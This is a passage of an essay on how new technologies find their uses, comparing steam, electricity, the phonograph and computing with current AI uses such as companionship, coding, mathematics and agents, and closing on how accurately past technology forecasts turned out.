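Estimates of how common this use is depend on how researchers measure it. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. Another 2025 study, by Marc Zao-Sanders, ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. He collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people are more likely to describe personal conversations than routine ones, such as getting help with a spreadsheet formula.

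ChatGPT's figures have the opposite weakness, since they exclude teenagers and miss apps such as Character.AI that people use mainly for company. A small share of messages can also come from many people. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 1.9 per cent was about 50 million messages a day. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey can't show whether chatbot use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

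The phonograph is a close parallel. Edison knew people would want recorded music but ranked it below dictation. Similarly, anyone who had read Weizenbaum knew people would confide in a chatbot, but OpenAI still treated its withdrawal of GPT-4o as a routine software update.

### Faster coding, slower software

The best evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one step of a longer process comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

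Three generations of tools came out between 2022 and 2026. The first completed lines as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on an assigned task. This is the combined effect of all three on each stage of making software:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
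| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for people to use) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking numbers to weak links, the steps that people must still do and that AI had sped up much less, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for cars and steering wheels, because extra steering wheels cannot make up for a missing car, and above one when either input can largely replace the other.

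A simplified version of their model shows how tight the limit is. Suppose a program needs code and human checking in equal measure, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × checking⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and checking stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If code rises tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and further code adds almost nothing. Doubling both code and checking would double output.

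The same researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers had released more new apps since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps had not risen. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the researchers could not tell which from the data.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company gave them AI tools without spending limits.

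The company came close to doubling in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept rising with practice. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days. Most of the gain was in newer projects and very little in old ones, much as electric motors brought gains sooner in new factories than in ones designed around a steam engine.

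Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, although less careful reviewers might also notice fewer mistakes. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the company's results as an upper bound because conditions there were so favourable.

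Scientists describe the same shift. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. A chemist with twice as many ideas and the same laboratory has to choose which to test, though having more good ideas is not in itself a loss. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for research funders.

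### Mathematics

Mathematics doesn't depend on laboratory experiments, so it shows what happens when checking also becomes quick. AI systems now settle problems that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. A spinning globe, for example, keeps its axis on the same line. Claude's paper gives a transformation that has no such part, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

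Two days later came six papers in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. It proved the main result in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, which works like this:

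1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean's exact notation.
2. The author, human or AI, writes the proof as a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.
3. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

A reader no longer has to trust the author or follow the argument to know that it is valid, though someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this kind of automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, where AI has found better algorithms.

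Other bottlenecks then became visible. Besides establishing that a result was true, a paper had always shown that its author understood the subject, because writing one was so hard. Conferences and universities relied on this. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences had each drawn about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

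For 2027 the committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining every submission. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a related proposal for hiring. A group of faculty in the field want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

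In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof builds on.

Proving theorems with AI is an old use by the definitions applied to the earlier cases. Mathematicians had already posed the questions, and the answers took the form of papers with a named author. Claude's five pages look much more like the work of a human mathematician than some earlier mathematics done with computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases that nobody could check by hand.

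The scale is new, and so are the effects on conferences and hiring. AI mathematics resembles the railway in this respect. A new use of AI proofs would more likely come from a field where hardly anyone proved anything before. For example, engineers have known for decades how to prove that a program does what its specification requires, but the work was so expensive that they did it for very few programs.

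### Teams of agents

Some companies have started to redesign work around AI. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and keep working until it finishes a task. OpenAI built its agent, Codex, for programmers, but by about April 2026 OpenAI's own lawyers, recruiters and finance staff had made it their main AI tool. In May 2026 about 70 per cent of a sample of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would have taken a person more than an hour, according to a model's estimate that OpenAI calls directional. The heaviest users at OpenAI ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, with several agents working at once.

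People work differently when they hand over a whole task, even when the result looks the same. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical session with its coding agent took one instruction. Part of this difference remained when both used the same model, so product design matters, as Koomen said.

Few people work this way yet. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that under 1 per cent of ordinary consumers use agents like Codex, compared with 17 per cent inside companies. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). That is about 1 per cent of ChatGPT's billion or more users.

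Teams of agents often copy human institutions. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, rather like a seminar. Sakana AI's AI Scientist starts with an idea, runs experiments in software, and drafts a paper, which a model then reviews as a journal referee would. Copying an institution that works is a reasonable start, but referees and seminars exist partly because experts are scarce and busy. Agents are neither, so the best arrangement for them may be quite different.

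He and colleagues studied a software company whose target mentioned only pull requests. Engineers met the target by having AI write about 90 per cent of the pull requests, and reviewing shifted from people to machines because people could not keep up. The company had not announced this redesign of its work.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), the economists Martin Neil Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto examine whether these changes will raise productivity for a few years or for decades. They compare generative AI, which produces text, images and code, with three older inventions.

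The light bulb raised productivity once, so growth was faster while bulbs spread and returned to normal when everybody had them. The dynamo's effect lasted much longer because it was a general-purpose technology. The microscope helped people make other discoveries. Economists call this an invention of a method of invention, and it can also raise growth for a long time because it makes research more productive.

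Suppose output per hour would normally grow by 1.5 per cent a year. A light bulb that makes every workplace 5 per cent more productive, and takes ten years to spread, raises growth to about 2 per cent for those ten years. A dynamo or microscope might raise it to 2 per cent permanently. After ten years, output per hour is 5 per cent higher in both cases than it would otherwise have been. After forty years, it is still 5 per cent higher with the bulb, but 22 per cent higher with the dynamo or microscope. Economists therefore cannot tell from the first decade of national statistics which kind of invention AI is, and have to look at what people do with it.

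Baily and his co-authors concluded that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They expect it to raise productivity, but think the gain in growth depends on how quickly businesses adopt it. They also think adoption will probably be risky.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that different uses of AI resemble different older technologies. Gmail's drafting button is at best like the light bulb, because it makes one task a little quicker and leads to nothing else. One-off programs written by people who are not programmers look more like the dynamo, since each one can change how somebody works. The comparison with the microscope is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as soon as an AI writes it. It is weaker in laboratory science, where a new hypothesis has to wait for experiments.

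Early uses of a technology can also help pay for later ones. Edison sold electric light first, and the wires he laid for it later carried power to motors. Similarly, people who subscribe to chatbots for help with recipes and emails help pay for the models that AI companies now use on mathematics.

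## Why imitation comes first, and technologies that do not fit

The table compares the seven cases, with the phonograph, the telephone and radio in separate rows. The lag is the time from the first commercial use until the later use was an ordinary business. Any effect on national productivity usually took longer.

| Technology | First main use | What people copied | Later use | Lag | Who foresaw the later use |
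|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Draining mines, feeding waterwheels | Function, and the mill's organisation | Turning machinery directly | About 70 years | Savery, in 1698 |
| Electric light | Lighting rooms that had gas | Function, form and organisation | Motors and appliances on the same wires | 5 to 25 years | Edison, in 1878 |
| Electric motor | Turning a steam factory's line shafts | Function and organisation | A motor on each machine, in a redesigned factory | About 40 years | Engineers, from 1891 |
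| Phonograph | Office dictation | Function | Recorded music | A few years | Edison, who ranked it below dictation |
| Telephone | Business and urgent messages | Function | Social calls | None for callers, about 50 years for the companies | The companies knew and disapproved |
| Radio | Messages to ships | Function | Broadcasting | About 20 years | Budapest had a wired version in 1893 |
| Office computer | Payroll | Function and organisation | Spreadsheets | About 25 years | Some people, in outline |
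| Internet services | Electronic newspapers, malls and directories | Function and form | Ranking by links, open encyclopaedias, feeds | 15 to 25 years | Some people, in outline |
| Language models | Editing, looking things up, advice | Function | Programs for a single occasion, agents | Under 4 years so far | Too early to judge |

Someone had usually named the later use, so ignorance can't be the whole reason for the delay. There are five other possible reasons: owners had old equipment that was still worth running, new uses lacked the complements they needed, early machines were crude, buyers wanted something they recognised, and people kept old habits of thought. All five can be true, but they explain different cases.

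### The replacement rule

American factory owners who kept their steam-era plants were in effect following a rule that economists apply to old machinery in general: keep the old plant while its running cost is below the full cost of a new one. Running cost is what the owner must go on paying, such as wages and materials. Full cost adds the price of the building and machines, spread over everything they will produce.Here is the rule with invented numbers for a cotton mill, with wages shown separately:

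| Cost per bolt of cloth | Old steam mill | New electric mill |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $5 | $3 |
| Cotton and power | $3 | $3 |
| Building and machinery | Already spent | $3 |
| Still to pay | $8 | $9 |

The electric mill needs two-fifths less labour, but an owner who scrapped the steam mill to build it would lose a dollar on every bolt.

Replacing the old mill can become worthwhile in two ways. If better machines cut the full cost of new mills by 2 per cent a year, that cost falls below $8 after six years. Alternatively, a 50 per cent rise in wages brings both mills to $10.50, and with any larger rise it pays to scrap the old one. American industrial wages rose by at least that much before the factory boom of the 1920s, but the figures here are invented, so the close match is a coincidence.

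The rule leads to imitation because it applies to each part of a plant separately. Suppose the steam engine costs 30 cents a bolt to run, and a motor would cost 24 cents including its purchase price. The owner buys the motor but leaves the overhead shafts in place because they cost little to keep, so the mill ends up with an electric motor turning shafts designed for steam. This can happen even if the owner has visited a better mill and understood it perfectly. An eighteenth-century mill owner with a good waterwheel was in the same position when choosing an engine to pump water back to it.

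Expecting a technology to improve is another reason to put off buying it. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that this may be why American industry took up computers more slowly than electricity, since the price of computing was falling at least a hundred times as fast as the price of electricity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a computer costs $1 million and saves $200,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five years, but its price falls by 30 per cent every year. A firm that waits a year gives up $200,000 in savings but pays $300,000 less. Waiting a second year cuts the price by another $210,000, which is still slightly more than the savings given up. A third year would cut it by only $147,000, so the firm should buy after two years.

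If old equipment causes the delay, we would expect people without it to skip the imitative stage. Japan's small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to looms with their own motors. American firms building new factories also adopted the new layouts sooner than firms with old factories.

Some evidence goes against the rule. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that most of the industries that switched quickly to electricity had been heavy users of steam. But those industries also had the most to gain from cheaper power, and the figures include motors that turned old shafts, so they don't show which industries rebuilt their factories.

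The rule also can't explain imitation by newcomers. IBM and MCI owned no shops, yet each opened an online shopping mall.

### Old jobs already have what they need

Missing complements explain some delays that the replacement rule does not. When a technology takes over an old job, its complements are already in place. Edison's customers already wanted light after dark and had wall brackets to hang the lamps from. By contrast, the electric iron had to wait for daytime current, the spreadsheet for a cheap computer on one person's desk, and recorded books for a disc that could hold a chapter.

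*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, describes how Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure steam engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines bought them because they burned much less coal, which was very expensive there. Textile mills could use them economically only after engineers developed a stronger boiler in the early 1840s.

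Until then the steam engine was too crude and expensive for most jobs. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. The figure fell to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Crafts puts the yearly cost of a horsepower at £33.50 in 1760, £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Owners of flooding mines would pay the 1760 price, but few mill owners would if they could use a river for power.

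The crudeness of new technologies explains why their first uses were narrow better than it explains why those uses imitated old ones. Early radio, for example, could send only Morse code, but it found its market at sea, where the telegraph had never reached.

The best evidence that buyers need something familiar is Edison's lamps, which supporters of robust design cite. More generally, a familiar use helps with pricing, because a seller can tell a buyer what a machine is worth if it does a job the buyer already pays for. Dictation machines competed with stenographers' wages, GE justified its Univac by the payroll, and one motor maker won customers by promising smaller coal bills. Saloon customers had no existing bill for listening to music, but Louis Glass's coin slot let them find out what a song was worth to them without anyone estimating it first.

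Most of the evidence for the popular explanation, that people imitate old uses out of habits of thought, comes from telephone managers trained on the telegraph and the builders of the first news websites. The website builders knew there were better options, so their imitation came more from organisational habit than from a failure to imagine something better. Habit explains the factories least well, because engineers described the better arrangement in print thirty years before most owners adopted it.

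### X-rays, penicillin and the atomic bomb

Some technologies seem to begin with a new use, and X-rays are the clearest case. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895, and within about three months doctors in several countries were using them to find bullets and examine broken bones. Surgeons had previously probed the wound or cut into the body. Only the form of the result, a photograph, was old.

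X-rays also support the explanation based on complements. Many physics laboratories already had the right kind of glass tube, and photographic plates were widely sold, so doctors could start using X-rays almost immediately.

Penicillin fits the pattern of imitation less neatly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and in 1929 he proposed using its juice in the laboratory to isolate bacteria that it did not kill. He also suggested it as an antiseptic, a familiar kind of product. The use that made it famous, curing infections inside the body, came after Howard Florey's team at Oxford tested it on mice in 1940 and manufacturers learned to grow the mould in bulk. Even this use was not wholly new, because sulfa drugs had cured some infections since the mid-1930s.

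Even the atomic bomb was first put to an old use. American aircraft dropped it on a city five months after they had burned much of Tokyo with ordinary bombs, killing perhaps 100,000 people. Its newer use was deterrence, which means keeping a weapon mainly to discourage attack. Fortresses and fleets had also deterred attacks, but badly. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, foresaw the bomb's use as a deterrent in 1940, when they wrote that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. Nuclear power stations came later, and in them the reactor took the place of the boiler.

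X-rays and penicillin, unlike steam and the electric lamp, each began as an effect that a scientist noticed without looking for it, so there was no established machine for them to replace. Edison developed the electric lamp to sell lighting, which people already bought. Two examples can't establish a rule, and Edison also came upon the phonograph nearly by accident, yet it was put to use taking dictation, which stenographers already did.

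### Technologies that kept their first use

The cotton gin pulled fibre from seeds in the 1790s and still does. Submarines have remained mostly weapons, and *Engines of power*, a study of how new technologies change armed forces, contrasts them with electricity. Neither the cotton gin nor the submarine became general-purpose, but a technology can keep one broad use and still change a great deal, as railways did.

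The three-masted sailing ship is an older example. It carried cargo, passengers and guns from the fifteenth century until steamships replaced it. Bekar and colleagues count it as general-purpose because world trade came to depend on it. They also trace an early step towards the dynamo to these ships. Columbus's navigators found that the angle between their compass needles and true north changed as they crossed the Atlantic. The problem drew attention to magnetism, which William Gilbert turned into a science in 1600. A forecaster who correctly listed every future use of the sailing ship would still have missed its contribution to the dynamo.

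### How famous successes bias the sample

Every technology in the opening table is famous, and people remember the phonograph's early days because of what came later. The historian David Edgerton, in *Creole technologies and global histories*, complains that most accounts of technology follow the early life of things that later became important, so they describe neither what people were using at the time nor what they were inventing. In the strategy+business interview *Technology and Its Discontents*, he adds that most inventions fail and that historians should study those too.

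Looking only at successful technologies can mislead us about whether imitation helps. Suppose 900 inventions begin by imitating an old use and 100 begin with a new one, and that one in a hundred of the imitators and one in twenty of the others become great successes. History books would then describe nine successes that began as imitations and five that did not. A reader would correctly find that 64 per cent of great technologies started by imitating an old use, but might conclude that imitation is a good sign, even though the imitators succeeded only a fifth as often.

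The seven cases show that a technology with modest, old-fashioned beginnings can become important, but they are little evidence of the odds for the next product that merely copies an old one. The failures within the cases are a partial check, and many of them were imitations, including Viewtron, the malls of 1996 and Time Warner's network in Orlando. Road steam coaches also failed. Nobody has collected a proper sample of forgotten inventions sorted by their first use, so the success rates are unknown.

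The same bias affects judgments about foresight. Historians look for someone who predicted the telephone's later uses, and usually find one, but they don't look for predictions about products nobody remembers.

### Old technologies in use

Edgerton argues more broadly that historians should date technologies by when people used them most. By that measure, the age of the horse came late. Horse transport in Britain peaked in the early twentieth century, long after the railways arrived, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station. In 1924 the largest British railway company owned about 10,000 locomotives and 10,000 horses. American farms had 11 million horses in 1880 and more than 21 million in 1915. Germany gathered 625,000 horses for its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

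Britain's waterwheels followed a similar course. According to Crafts, citing the historian John Kanefsky, water supplied 120,000 horsepower in 1800 and steam supplied 35,000. By 1830 each supplied 160,000. Water power kept growing, to 230,000 in 1870, although steam had by then passed two million.

A new technology can therefore increase the use of an old one, as trains did with horses and pumping engines did with waterwheels. These cases make imitation look less like a stage to hurry through. They don't show that new technologies matter little, a claim Edgerton told strategy+business he does not want to make.

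### Is "general-purpose technology" a useful category?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share the label "general-purpose technology". Bekar and colleagues, who defend the concept, report his main objections. He argues that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin may do more for productivity than many things with lots of uses, such as the felt-tip pen. He also thinks economists have the history wrong. In his view, the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible, rather than the dynamo, which engineers had been working on for decades.

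Bekar and colleagues reply that the theory allows a single-purpose machine to have large effects. The felt-tip pen fails their tests because it has close substitutes. On the turbine, they answer that a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge, so it is a mistake to look for one crucial machine. They compare the term "general-purpose technology" to "monopoly", which groups firms that differ in many ways but set prices similarly.

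These are reasonable answers, but the test about substitutes is hard to apply. In 1830 steam had an excellent substitute that supplied exactly as much power. Edgerton goes further, and a review in American Scientist quotes him: "alternatives exist for nearly all technologies". If he is right, whether a technology passes the test depends on how good an alternative has to be to count as a close substitute.

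Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested the concept with data in 2004. Patents must cite the earlier patents they build on, so an invention with many uses should collect citations from many industries. Moser and Nicholas took American patents from the 1920s in four groups (electrical, chemical, mechanical and other) and traced the citations they received between 1976 and 2002. They measured generality with an index of concentration, and the usual version works like this:

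generality = 1 − the sum of the squares of each industry's share of the citations

A patent cited by only one industry has a generality score of 0. If two industries each supply half the citations, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and ten equal industries give 0.9. Electrical patents were more original than the others, in that they cited fewer earlier patents. But they had lower generality scores, received fewer citations each, and stopped being cited sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology, and that broader scientific advances led to the productivity gains of the 1920s.

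*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) replies that inventors stop citing what everybody knows. Someone who patents a toaster has no reason to cite an electrical patent from the 1880s. The paper adapts Solow's joke about computers, saying that we find electricity "everywhere but in the patent statistics". Bekar and colleagues add that the factory layouts behind the gains of the 1920s were largely unpatented, and that one highly general "chemical" discovery was an alloy for electrical contacts.

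The replies are convincing about citations. Bekar and colleagues also argue that a lack of patent evidence can never prove that a technology is not general-purpose. This is logically correct, but it makes the concept harder to test.

Kander and her co-authors compared electricity use with energy productivity, the value added per unit of energy used, in four Swedish industries up to 1987. An industry can raise its energy productivity just by buying electricity, because the heat losses then occur at the power station, so they recalculated the figure as if each industry had burned the fuel itself. In industries with many uses for electricity, chiefly machinery and chemicals, energy productivity still moved with electricity use over the long run. This suggests that electricity brought gains beyond saving fuel, but it does not show that electricity was more general than chemistry, the claim Moser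 and Nicholas had questioned.

### How much growth, and how late

Crafts used growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker into its sources, to compare steam, electricity and computing. For each technology, he counted the growth from giving workers more of the new equipment and the growth from getting better at making the equipment or supplying its services.

British steam engines between 1850 and 1870 show how it works:

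1. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year.
2. The owners of steam engines received about 1.2 per cent of national income, which serves as a measure of how much the engines contributed to output. So the extra engines added 5.2 × 0.012, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.
3. Steam power also became cheaper to supply, which added about another 0.06.
4. Railways, which ran on steam, added 0.26 in the same way. The total was 0.38 percentage points a year.

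The table gives the results from Crafts's 2003 paper on steam and from his *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). The electricity figures are approximate.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | about 0.35 |
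| | 1919–1929 | about 1.0 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The computing figures use price indexes that adjust for improvements in the machines, but no such indexes exist for steam. Crafts estimates that this raises the computing figures by a little under 0.2 points. Even after subtracting this, computing contributed more in the slow years before 1990 than steam did at its peak.

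The 1920s figure for electricity includes about 0.7 points for factories' gains from reorganising around motors, and would be about 0.3 without those gains. The other rows leave out gains of this kind because Crafts found no reliable way to measure them. For steam, he worked out an upper limit by crediting it with every efficiency gain in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860, which would add only 0.22 points a year.

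The length of the lag depends on the starting date and the effect being measured. Crafts puts the lag for steam at about 80 years from Watt's 1769 patent, and in the version published in 2004 he puts its peak impact at about 100 years after the patent. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 adds 57 years to either figure. Electricity and computers each took about 40 years, counting from Pearl Street and GE's Univac respectively.

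But Crafts estimates that computing was already adding a good deal to growth when Solow joked that it was missing from the productivity statistics. Total productivity growth was slow in those years partly for other reasons. Crafts therefore thinks the real paradox is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that AI may also raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, but computing is only one precedent.

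A general-purpose technology also need not cause a slump followed by a surge. Bekar and colleagues found that only the early economic models predicted both as inevitable. Those models unrealistically assumed that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology the moment it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life.

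## How well uses have been forecast, and what that implies for transformative AI

Inventors and investors have to guess what a new technology is worth, though economic models can assume that they know. Nathan Rosenberg, the Stanford economist who used broadcasting as an example of uncertain uses, thought that getting an invention to work does surprisingly little to improve these guesses. He gave a talk on this in June 1994, reported in Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, and expanded it two years later into *Uncertainty and Technological Change*.

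Rosenberg argued that around 80 per cent of spending on research and development goes on improving products that already exist. Most of a technology's eventual uses depend on that later work. He was disagreeing with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the entrepreneur who first sells an invention settles the big questions and everyone afterwards merely imitates.

### Why a working invention still surprises people

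Rosenberg's main example was the laser, first built in 1960. Within about 35 years people were using it to repair retinas, cut cloth, play compact discs and print documents. Its largest effect was on the telephone. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 calls at once. In 1988 the first one to use optical fibre, which carries laser light through glass, could handle 40,000. Yet the patent department at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser. Charles Townes, one of its inventors, recalled the department's explanation that light waves "had never been of any importance to communications".

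Rosenberg gave several reasons why such mistakes are so easy to make:

1. New technologies start out crude, and forecasters judge them as they are. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected the gas turbine for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.
2. The value of one invention can depend on another that doesn't exist yet. Optical fibre of the early 1960s was too poor to carry telephone calls.
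3. People find it hard to imagine a whole new system, so they see the new technology as a supplement to the old one, as canal companies saw railways.
4. Inventors usually set out to solve a narrow problem, and the solution turns out to fit others. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and by the 1990s were using them for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.
5. The largest effects may come in a distant industry. Rosenberg thought computers had improved air travel at least as much as the aircraft industry's own research had.
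6. A technology also has to meet a need at a price people will pay. Concorde flew superbly and lost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars.

A rival can also make any of these forecasts worthless. Communication satellites had excellent prospects until optical fibre arrived.

Rosenberg thought "ignorance" was a better word than "uncertainty" here, because people often can't attach even rough probabilities to the possible uses of a new technology. If he is right, an investor who multiplies the value of each future use by its probability often has no basis for the probabilities.

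### Famous mistakes that people did not quite make

Several well-known stories of failed foresight are weaker than they sound, including some of Rosenberg's. Bell Labs' lawyers missed the laser's most important use, communications, but the inventors saw it, and the patent application Bell Labs filed in 1958 was titled "Masers and Maser Communications System". Rosenberg also wrote that people long regarded the steam engine exclusively as a pump, but Savery's 1698 patent mentioned mills.

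Bell Labs showed reporters a radio with transistors in place of tubes on the day it announced the transistor in 1948. The first transistor radio on sale was American, the Regency TR-1 of 1954, and Sony's followed in 1955. Another popular story nevertheless says that AT&T could think of no use for the transistor except hearing aids, sold the rights to Sony for $25,000, and watched Sony invent the transistor radio. AT&T in fact licensed the transistor to dozens of firms on similar terms while the US government was suing it under antitrust law. The story has some basis, since Sony's founders did recall advice to make hearing aids.

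IBM's Thomas Watson is usually credited with saying that the world needed only five computers. The line probably grew out of his son's 1953 remark to shareholders that IBM had expected five orders on a sales trip and got eighteen.

Rosenberg admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and he took his examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, which are the ones people were most likely to have underestimated. To find out how often forecasters are right, one needs lists of predictions written down in advance and scored later by someone else.

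### Marking the predictions for the year 2000

The best-known list of this kind is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It names a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to mark each one as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?").

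A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. If two experts gave a forecast 1, four gave it 2 and two gave it 3, the average would be exactly 2 and the forecast would pass. If one of those experts had marked it "Not Yet" instead of "Okay", it would have failed. The method therefore counts a forecast as a miss if it had the right idea but expected it too soon.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

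Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser checked whether they meant odds that high by looking at a second, "less likely" list in the same book. They described the forecasts on that list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. They considered the hundred main forecasts likelier, so they must have put them above 83 per cent. Getting 45 right is very poor by that standard. When untrained people answering quiz questions say they are 90 per cent sure, they are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

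Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, but in every other field, fewer than half were. He attributed the difference to steadily falling costs in the first two fields, which let more people experiment and so kept the trend going. Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate from a reliable trend in computers but had no such trend for hibernation.

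### Forecasts of capability, use and timing

A prediction about technology can be right about what will be possible and wrong about what people will do with it. For example, mining with nuclear explosives was possible by 1962, when the American government used one to dig a crater in Nevada about 100 metres deep, but people did not want the fallout. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), an essay on the 1967 forecasts, makes the same point about automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by then but unpopular.

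Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise helped very little, and experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. People who predicted that things would stay the same were not noticeably more accurate than those who predicted change.

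Wise's result supports Rosenberg's view and draws on a much wider set of predictions than Rosenberg's anecdotes. It also fits the cases in this history. Engineers described the electric factory well in the 1890s, but nobody seems to have predicted what it would do to national productivity or when.

Forecasters also overestimate how widely some technologies will be adopted and underestimate others. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviews fifty years of predictions about American manufacturing and finds that factories adopted the integration technologies of the 1980s less than forecasters expected, and the internet far more.

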